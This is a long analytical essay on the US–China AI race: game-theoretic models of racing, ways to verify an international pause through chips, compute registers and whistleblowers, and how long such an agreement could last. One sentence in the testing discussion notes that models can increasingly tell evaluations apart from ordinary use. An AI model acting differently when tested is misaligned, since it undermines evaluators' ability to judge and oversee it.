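*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also models how careful developers choose to be while they build AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

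If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. It uses its lead to be safer, much as Amodei proposed to do with a lead built on chip controls. If enmity falls by half, the same lead allows twice as much safety, up to that maximum.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. When μ and e are both 1 and no team knows any team's capabilities, the chance is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

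More surprisingly, knowledge can make things worse too. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Their own capability only | 33 percent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42 percent |

Teams that learn they are nearly tied take fewer safety precautions to get ahead. When the teams are less hostile, the order of the last two rows can reverse. For example, if e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is about 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's.

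In this model, the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its terms, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy in a highly decisive race, as in the table, but safer in a less decisive one, because a country that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

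They illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials already believed they were well behind, and they hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviets had revealed their real numbers, there might have been less of a race. With satellites, openness intensified the race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had allowed to drift. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. A few cases chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, but they show that secrecy and openness can each make a race worse.

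Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. Scientists published important work on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable and American researchers started to conceal their results. If AI follows the same path, Kreps's case for openness is strong in the early years but weakens as the technology gets close. American and Chinese models are only months apart, so detailed news of each other's progress could encourage the two countries to speed up.

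An inspection scheme that shows how close the two sides are may speed up the race. If an inspector reports that one side is two weeks behind, the other may hurry. This is less of a problem for a scheme that shows whether each side has stopped, because a report that one side's data centre is idle gives the other a reason to hold back.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the eventual loser's tests are dangerous too. Each side then invests less in safety, because its own care removes only part of the risk. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI development is such a race, since it happened before anyone had won.

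### Which game describes the race

Grace's players choose whether to build at all, but most proposals for pacing concern speed. Abraham and colleagues' model fits these better. Each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to get it. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, and if both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

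(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If x is 0.3, for example, accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, so it gains a fifth of the difference between winning and losing. Where hurrying makes little difference to who wins, even a modest danger is enough to turn the race into an assurance game.

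Unlike the two countries in this model, the United States and China are not equally placed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one country a lead and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how much each country fears losing control, both pause, both race, each does what it expects the other to do, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. In the last case, the leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. American advocates of racing fear that China would do this if the United States paused. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier study of such races, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

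Roussel and colleagues find that mutual racing is most likely when the two countries are close to level. They concede there is little room for a moratorium now, but think that room is growing as experts and the public become more worried. Governments may not share the public's worry. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 percent figure is the group's own reading of expert surveys.

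Other writers choose a game on different grounds:

- Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.
- Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same result after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they expect cooperation and deterrence to reduce the risks. Someone who expected less from cooperation would not make that change.
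- Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Adding cumulative catastrophic risks could make cooperation possible.
- Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, see an assurance game because both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes. This is a reasonable account of ordinary AI products, but it does not answer someone who expects the first superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

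Most of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger and the prize. Sacks and Trump think the danger is small, so they can call the race a prisoner's dilemma without contradicting themselves. To make the same claim, Aschenbrenner, who thinks the danger is serious, would have to show that the prize is large enough, or the risk low enough, for a government to cheat even if its rival had really stopped.

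In an assurance game, how sure a government must be that its rival will stop depends on the danger. In Grace's game with p at 0.5, abstaining is the better bet only for a player who is more than 80 percent sure that the other will abstain. With p at 0.6, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Ash's main fear was that a rival would build in secret, succeed in aligning its AI and win outright. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that no loss, however bad, can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the worse it would be to lose, the surer a government has to be of its rival before it stops. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

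## Whether each side could check what the other is doing

In an assurance game, a government stops only if it is fairly sure that its rival has stopped too, and neither Washington nor Beijing would take the other's word for it. They would need verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. For AI, this mostly means monitoring chips, because they are physical objects and a few companies make nearly all of the best ones, while anyone can copy data and algorithms in moments. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can also measure computing power.

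In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large stock of undeclared ones. Neither check is much use alone, because a country could cheat with the chips that weren't being checked. Their report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes nearly all ordinary computing.

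### Finding the chips

Each country would first declare its AI chips and their locations. The other would compare the declaration with chip companies' sales records, then send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin physical inspections immediately, because inspections require access but no new technology.

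Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. A country would then host fewer inspection visits and reveal only the general location of its chips. But this method depends on a secret digital key inside each chip, and current chips probably do not protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

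Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the estimate is so high because most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and because investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Kokotajlo similarly told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that a country could declare.

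The 98.5 percent figure is a forecast based on an estimate that a reader quotes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Under those assumptions, the team's 80 percent confidence interval for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore near the pessimistic end of the range, though the team says that its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain.

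The underlying estimate is a share of the world's chips, though Astral Codex Ten describes the result as 98.5 percent of China's. In Davidson's figures, China has 8 percent of the world's computing power before the deal. If the hidden chips came out of that, they would be 1.4 percent of the world's total but more than a sixth of China's. The median estimate, before allowing for the chance of detection, is a hidden stock equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If all of them could work together at full speed, they would take about 11 minutes to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's treaty allows for training a model.

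Smuggling shows how incomplete sales records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than 500 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

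Governments that had signed a treaty should do better, because they could demand the sellers' records. Many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that Beijing could easily find if it wanted to. Negotiators would have good reason to offer an amnesty for any chips declared at the start. But the amnesty would cover only the chips Beijing chose to declare, and the United States would still need another way to find the rest.

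### Checking what the chips do

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that the inputs to training runs have many other uses, and that whoever continued in secret while others paused could take the lead. Goldstein quotes this passage as a reason to doubt that past arms control is a good model for AI.

Anthropic's comparison is right about a training run inside a working data centre, but less so about the data centre itself, which satellites can see. The final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*. A data centre with 10,000 of the same chips could complete that run in 12 days. A satellite photograph would not show whether the data centre had spent those days training a model or answering customers' questions.

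Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chips' time is used. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check that the register is accurate and that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. A stricter limit is harder to verify because the register has to be more accurate. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At full speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000 of them, or 4 percent, so under MIRI's limit, leaving 5 percent of chip-hours unaccounted for could hide a violation. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole data centre for almost four months, so inspectors could detect it with much less accurate records.

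To test the register, inspectors could re-run a random sample of the declared jobs and check whether the results match. They would not need to re-run many. If 1 percent of the entries were false, the chance that a sample of 500 would miss all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. The difficulty is finding a data centre for the re-runs that both countries trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

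Baker and colleagues describe several kinds of hardware that could supply the evidence, and Scher and Thiergart add a way to restrict what chips can do. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but very little to answer a user in text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code.

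| Method | What it would show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Where declared chips are | Usable now, given access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Usable now, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Narrow connections between groups of chips | That the chips are not training a large model together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
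| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Whether the chips are doing the declared jobs | Could fit existing chips, but needs design, manufacture and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared jobs add up to the work done | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Security features built into chips | What each chip has run | Some exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |

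Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research first. They are more hopeful about one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records what the chip does and can restrict which other chips it connects to. They think engineers could probably design and test this version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Plan A estimates that its monitoring technology would take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

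These estimates are reasonably close, but they measure time from the start of a serious effort. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers still have basic questions to answer, including whether the copied signal needs amplifying and whether factories could make enough taps. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the built-in features and the external devices until there is much more progress. If AI has fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo's median forecast has it, there is just about enough time, but only if the work begins soon. Money should not be the obstacle. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

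### Asking people, and spying on them

Someone who works at an undeclared data centre can reveal it, which no device attached to a declared chip can do. Baker and colleagues therefore add three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering by national agencies. Governments already know how to use all three, and they can spy without the other side's permission.

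Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests giving whistleblowers anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum that covers their families. He models the rewards on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum would matter more in China, where an informant's relatives could suffer for the disclosure. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants.

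It is hard to say how well whistleblowing or intelligence gathering would expose a secret AI project. Such a project needs fewer people than a commercial AI company, and its managers would choose them for loyalty, so whistleblowers may be less likely. A government that learns of the project through intelligence may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing its source.

Several mediocre verification methods can be effective in combination. If six independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88 percent. Baker and colleagues call their six methods "largely independent", but a state that organised the cheating could weaken several at once. For example, it would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews by using a small, loyal staff. The combined chance of detection would then be lower,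 though probably still better than with any single method.

### Checking limits on research

In a June 2026 paper, Scher examines how governments could verify the research restrictions in MIRI's proposed agreement, but not which research they should ban. The main difficulty is that researchers can start work on a promising idea with very few chips. He cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's treaty would require registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-H100 cluster.

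Scher has two reasons to think verification could work anyway. The first is that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, and larger experiments are easier to detect. The second is that few people can advance the frontier, as MIRI's treaty paper pointed out. Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, although he calls this figure speculative.

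The paper lists 28 mechanisms, five of which are not verification in the usual sense, such as teaching researchers the rules. To find secret projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence, backed by interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. For known developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, he prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would seldom see trade secrets. Auditors could also work full-time inside the companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

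One strong proposal uses registered data centres to make secret research less valuable. Anyone who wanted to train a model there would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check it for relevant, previously unknown methods. A secret laboratory might use a few chips to discover a better algorithm, but it could not run that algorithm in a large registered data centre without inspectors finding it. It could still use the algorithm on hidden chips, so the check depends on how well inspectors can account for chips.

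Scher concedes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that automating AI research will make them harder to find. Today a secret project needs human experts, who might reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project will need only chips and a capable enough model. Governments could try to keep such models off monitored chips, but nobody can yet prove that a model is incapable of a particular task. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

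These concessions are a strong argument for acting early. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and whistleblowers and interviews would be much less useful under an agreement that began after AI had automated AI research. The risks of these methods also grow with the scope of the ban. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression. A system that searched researchers' computers and monitored their work would be easy to abuse.

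### When better algorithms replace chips

The case for watching chips depends on developers needing a lot of computing power to build a dangerous model. Better algorithms weaken that case because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

This is a serious problem for a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy saw thresholds in draft American and Chinese rules that started at 10²⁶ operations. As algorithms improved, a threshold fixed at that level would miss increasingly capable models, and even MIRI's much lower limit would become less effective.

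Researchers disagree about how quickly this would happen. MIRI's treaty paper cites a threefold reduction each year in the computation needed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the factor at about six, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 for developers matching an ability that others have already reached. After five years of threefold annual improvement, the training run that would take 16 H100s two years would take them three days. It would take a little over two hours if the annual improvement were sixfold, and about a minute if it were sixteenfold.

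The last figure is hardly believable as a forecast, because all these rates come from years when companies had more and more chips for experiments, and a treaty would limit those chips. Epoch AI finds that some algorithmic advances show their full value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, makes training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, while some other well-known innovations barely improve training. Better algorithms therefore undermine a limit on the size of each training run much more than control over the total supply of chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader argued that heavy restrictions on the chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithmic progress continued.

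Better algorithms could also let somebody train a frontier model without specialised data centres. At present this looks remote. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could recruit in secret. But if algorithms improved sixfold a year for three years, the requirement would fall below 0.05 percent, so this reassurance will not last long unless a treaty also slows research.

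Governments could also have the models tested. Scher suggests that outside evaluators look for improvements that a developer's declared chips and methods do not explain. This would detect progress from any source, including better data. However, evaluators can test only the models they have access to, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A surprising score would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

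Even perfect verification would show only that a country was following the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors could prove a developer had stayed below a limit without showing that its model was safe.

### When proving compliance is dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without giving a rival information it could use to attack that state. If no arrangement does both, the states keep arming, even though both would be better off under an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the competition between great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War.

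AI inspections have the same problem. A list of every large data centre would show a rival what to attack, and both sides have reason to worry about that if rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Inspectors who read training code could learn how to copy it. A country that also used these data centres for military work would risk exposing that work.

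The loss from declaring locations is probably small for the biggest data centres, because foreign intelligence agencies know about many of them already. Code and models are more sensitive, and engineers have designed ways to check them without showing them to the inspector. One design appears in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work out how to record the evidence. It works roughly like this:

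1. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but changing the data would change the fingerprint.
2. The inspector receives the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a sealed facility with no outside connection.
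4. The facility checks the data by repeating the computation, and releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether an approved model was answering users.

The design requires both countries to trust only simple parts that they can take apart and examine, so neither has to trust a complicated chip made by the other. If the design works, it resolves much of Chatham House's objection that China could not let outsiders see its developers' training processes and models. But both governments would have to believe that the sealed facility did not leak information, and neither is likely to until its own experts have spent a long time trying to break the system.

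Plan A deals with secrecy differently, by requiring companies to publish their research. Inspectors cannot steal what is already public, but publication also gives China the American methods that Washington most wants to protect. Sharing the research only between the two governments would not entirely solve the problem. One commenter on Plan A proposed stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, and restricting everyone else's access. Another replied that if researchers discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know and each could use it in secret.

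How much a country must reveal depends on what it has agreed to. It could show that its chips are not training large models by accepting low-bandwidth connections between them, without letting anyone see its code. But to show that it is training only permitted models, as Plan A requires, it has to provide evidence about the training itself. A halt is therefore easier to verify without exposing secrets, at least for the chips. MIRI's proposed ban on research would still risk exposing them, because inspectors would have to check laboratories' code and question the people who wrote it.

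## How long an agreement could hold

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. A country's response window is the time it has to act on a rival's breakout before the rival's gain becomes decisive. An agreement that gives both sides a comfortable window in its first year may not do so in its third, even if both have complied and neither has gained on the other.

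In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their AI under an agreement but keep adding chips. As the months pass, a country that decided to cheat would have more chips, so its breakout would succeed sooner. Deterring a breakout therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

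### Why a breakout gets faster

Compute grows in the model as

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

where K(t) is a country's computing power after t months, K₀ is the amount it started with and g is the monthly growth rate. Gan sets g so that compute doubles every six months. Four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year.

The leader's capability is F and the follower's is B. At 0 on this scale, AI can automate machine learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower improves at the rate

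dB/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(F − B)

The first term is the follower's own research. The parameter a is the speed this research would start at if the follower's AI were at level 0, and its research capacity grows at rate γ. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) adjusts for how much the follower's AI helps with research, relative to AI at level 0. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader. Copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, and this term is zero once the follower is ahead.

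In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and copying initially supplies 81 percent of its progress. If the leader halts alone, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The American lead may therefore last longer during a pause than the number of months the US is ahead.

Under an agreement, both countries stop developing frontier AI and the gap between them stays the same. But the follower's research capacity keeps growing while it goes unused. After two years that capacity is four times as large, and a follower that broke the agreement then would catch up in 5.74 months.

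### When deterrence costs too much

Gan gives each government four possible payoffs. A mutual pause is worth 2.5, a race is worth 1, and a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. A government that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors may discover a breakout in time for the rival to respond. The rival then restarts development, and both get the race payoff of 1.

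A government will not cheat if it has at least a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of complying. That percentage stays the same throughout the pause. But inspectors have to achieve it within the window, so if the window halves, they need twice as much monitoring. Each government will pay at most 1.5 for this, the difference between a mutual pause and a race. Cooperation is possible only if some level of monitoring, m, satisfies

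ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

for both countries. Here m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breakout, w is the window in months, and η is the cost of each unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. C, R and T are the payoffs from cooperating, racing and breaking out unanswered. The temptation to cheat, ξ, is ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], or 0.383 in the example. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that a country will pay for.

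With these numbers, the two sides are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring (worth paying up to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

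By month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

If a government cheats on an agreement that only just deters cheating, its breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring from the first day. By Gan's formula, the burden on each country would then be more than three times its gain from cooperating.

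An agreement also needs a standard for how quickly inspectors must detect a breakout, and a standard that is fast enough at first can become useless later. Suppose the two sides promise to detect any breakout within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up with the leader more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests tightening the standard as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart.

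### What changes the date

The shrinking window follows from the growth of compute, but the 18.9-month figure depends on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. The four payoffs depend on how much governments value survival and control, and no evidence guides those estimates. The monitoring cost and the rate at which compute doubles are also assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond.

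| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The window for answering a leader's breakout shrinks too | 12.4 |

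Matching the leader's safety research makes the pause safer for everyone, and so more valuable to both governments, without helping the follower catch up. Gan would write this matching into the agreement and have inspectors verify it. With monitoring at half the cost, the date of 31.8 months reflects the length of the pause, which is 36 months in the example. A breakout begun after that date could not succeed before the pause ended.

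The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's payoffs assume a less dangerous race than the rest of the model does, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so the follower could cheat without fear of a restart. Fear of AI may lead governments to an agreement, but too much fear can remove the threat that enforces it. In the model, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

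### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A would pause at the level of top human experts from about 2035 to 2040. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives three reasons why its authors want to finish within a decade or two:

- Political agreements decay. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
- The two countries might fail to find 1.5 percent of the chips, and a secret project using them could eventually gain a decisive advantage. The authors think this would take "somewhere north of a decade".
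- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, nobody could verify a ban.

Plan A's limit of more than a decade is compatible with Gan's 18.9 months because the two figures measure different things. Gan estimates how long two governments would be willing to keep deterring a breakout by a whole national programme. That programme only has to catch up with a frontier that isn't moving, and it can copy much of what it needs. Plan A estimates how long a small hidden project would take to go far beyond the frontier, where it would have nobody to copy.

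The number of chips explains less of the difference than one might expect. Gan estimates that the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would. The follower catches up in a year because it copies the leader. If it drew level in month 12 and the leader kept waiting, the model's equations imply that it would need about three more years to reach the top of the scale, which is still short of superintelligence. A hidden project would be even slower, because inspectors would track new chips from the factory and the project could add few to its stock.

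Gan also makes the strong assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frontier after a year, but a leader that waits the full 36 months still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. If all that mattered was who reached the top first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The assumption is more plausible if a rival could do serious harm with a temporary lead, for example by using AI to attack military networks.

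Both dangers apply to Plan A, and five years is a long time by Gan's measure. According to the equations, the follower would need little more than a month to catch up after a five-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation possible for about three years, and adding matched safety research would extend that to roughly three and a half.

Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which further shortens the time an agreement could hold. A follower that had the leader's compute but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it cheated on the first day, so at Gan's baseline cost an agreement could never begin. Plan A goes further and holds both countries at the same level of capability. This parity is meant to attract China, but it would make the agreement harder to keep because a country that cheated would be ahead at once. Gan therefore asks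 how large a lead would have to be to matter. If a breakout is decisive once it has made as much progress as an unrestricted programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation is never possible.

Better monitoring technology could help. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037 in the scenario. If inspectors could use them to question officials and engineers, monitoring could become much cheaper. In Gan's example, halving the cost in month 24 would make cooperation possible again, but the agreement would first have to survive the five months between month 18.9 and then.

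When the agreement starts also matters. In Plan A it begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and one author says in *Additional research for Plan A* that secret projects become much more worrying if it begins after that point. Those projects would then start with AI that could do much of their research.

The Plan A team worries more about the agreement collapsing openly than about secret projects. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author estimates a chance of about 20 percent over ten years that a secret project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the others to respond. This is higher than the team's estimate of less than 10 percent for a secret project winning, partly because it includes near misses. Another co-author estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades in the same period.

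### Ending a limit on purpose

The parties might also end an agreement because it has done its job, or leave it lawfully because they no longer want it. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies an achievement that would end the treaty, but most say how a country may leave. Several nuclear treaties allow withdrawal, after some months' notice, when "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still do not accept that it did so legally.

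Most supporters of a limit on AI want development to resume once it is safe, so the limit needs a better rule for when it ends. Finke's most important test of a possible ending condition is whether it tracks the danger, followed by how much freedom it leaves governments to change their minds, and then whether everyone could agree that the parties had met it. A fixed date is clear but unrelated to the danger. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts disagree on how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents is easy to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident, and a good record under the limit would not show that AI was safe without it.

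Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

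This is sensible because we know little about what safety will require. But an extension needs everyone's consent, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. The others would have to offer it something to stay. They would also be bargaining when a restart was most dangerous, because by then both sides would have five years of extra compute.

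### What happens after a collapse

In Gan's example, an unrestricted leader takes 18 months to get from one end of the capability scale to the other. After a 36-month pause that stops research but lets countries keep building data centres, the leader has 64 times as much compute and takes 3.6 months. This faster restart may be acceptable if alignment researchers have used the time well. But if the agreement collapses before they have finished, developers have less time to notice mistakes than they would have had without the agreement.

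Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in his article for Forethought, calling the stored-up compute "dry tinder". In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes rapid self-improvement about five times as fast. By that estimate, a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and about a day if it failed in 2040. Under Gan's more cautious assumption, that research speeds up with the square root of compute, the process would still take less than four days in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement had banned them from using, and a cheat could adopt these almost immediately.

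A possible restart also makes the pause less stable. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected its rival of preparing to try would be tempted to go first. This instability matters less the greater the danger without a pause. Davidson thinks it is a minor drawback for someone who is almost certain that an ordinary race would kill everyone. But a failed pause could make things much worse if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress gradual and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* has a co-author who largely agrees, and who warns that a badly run pause can also use up political will and the leader's advantage.

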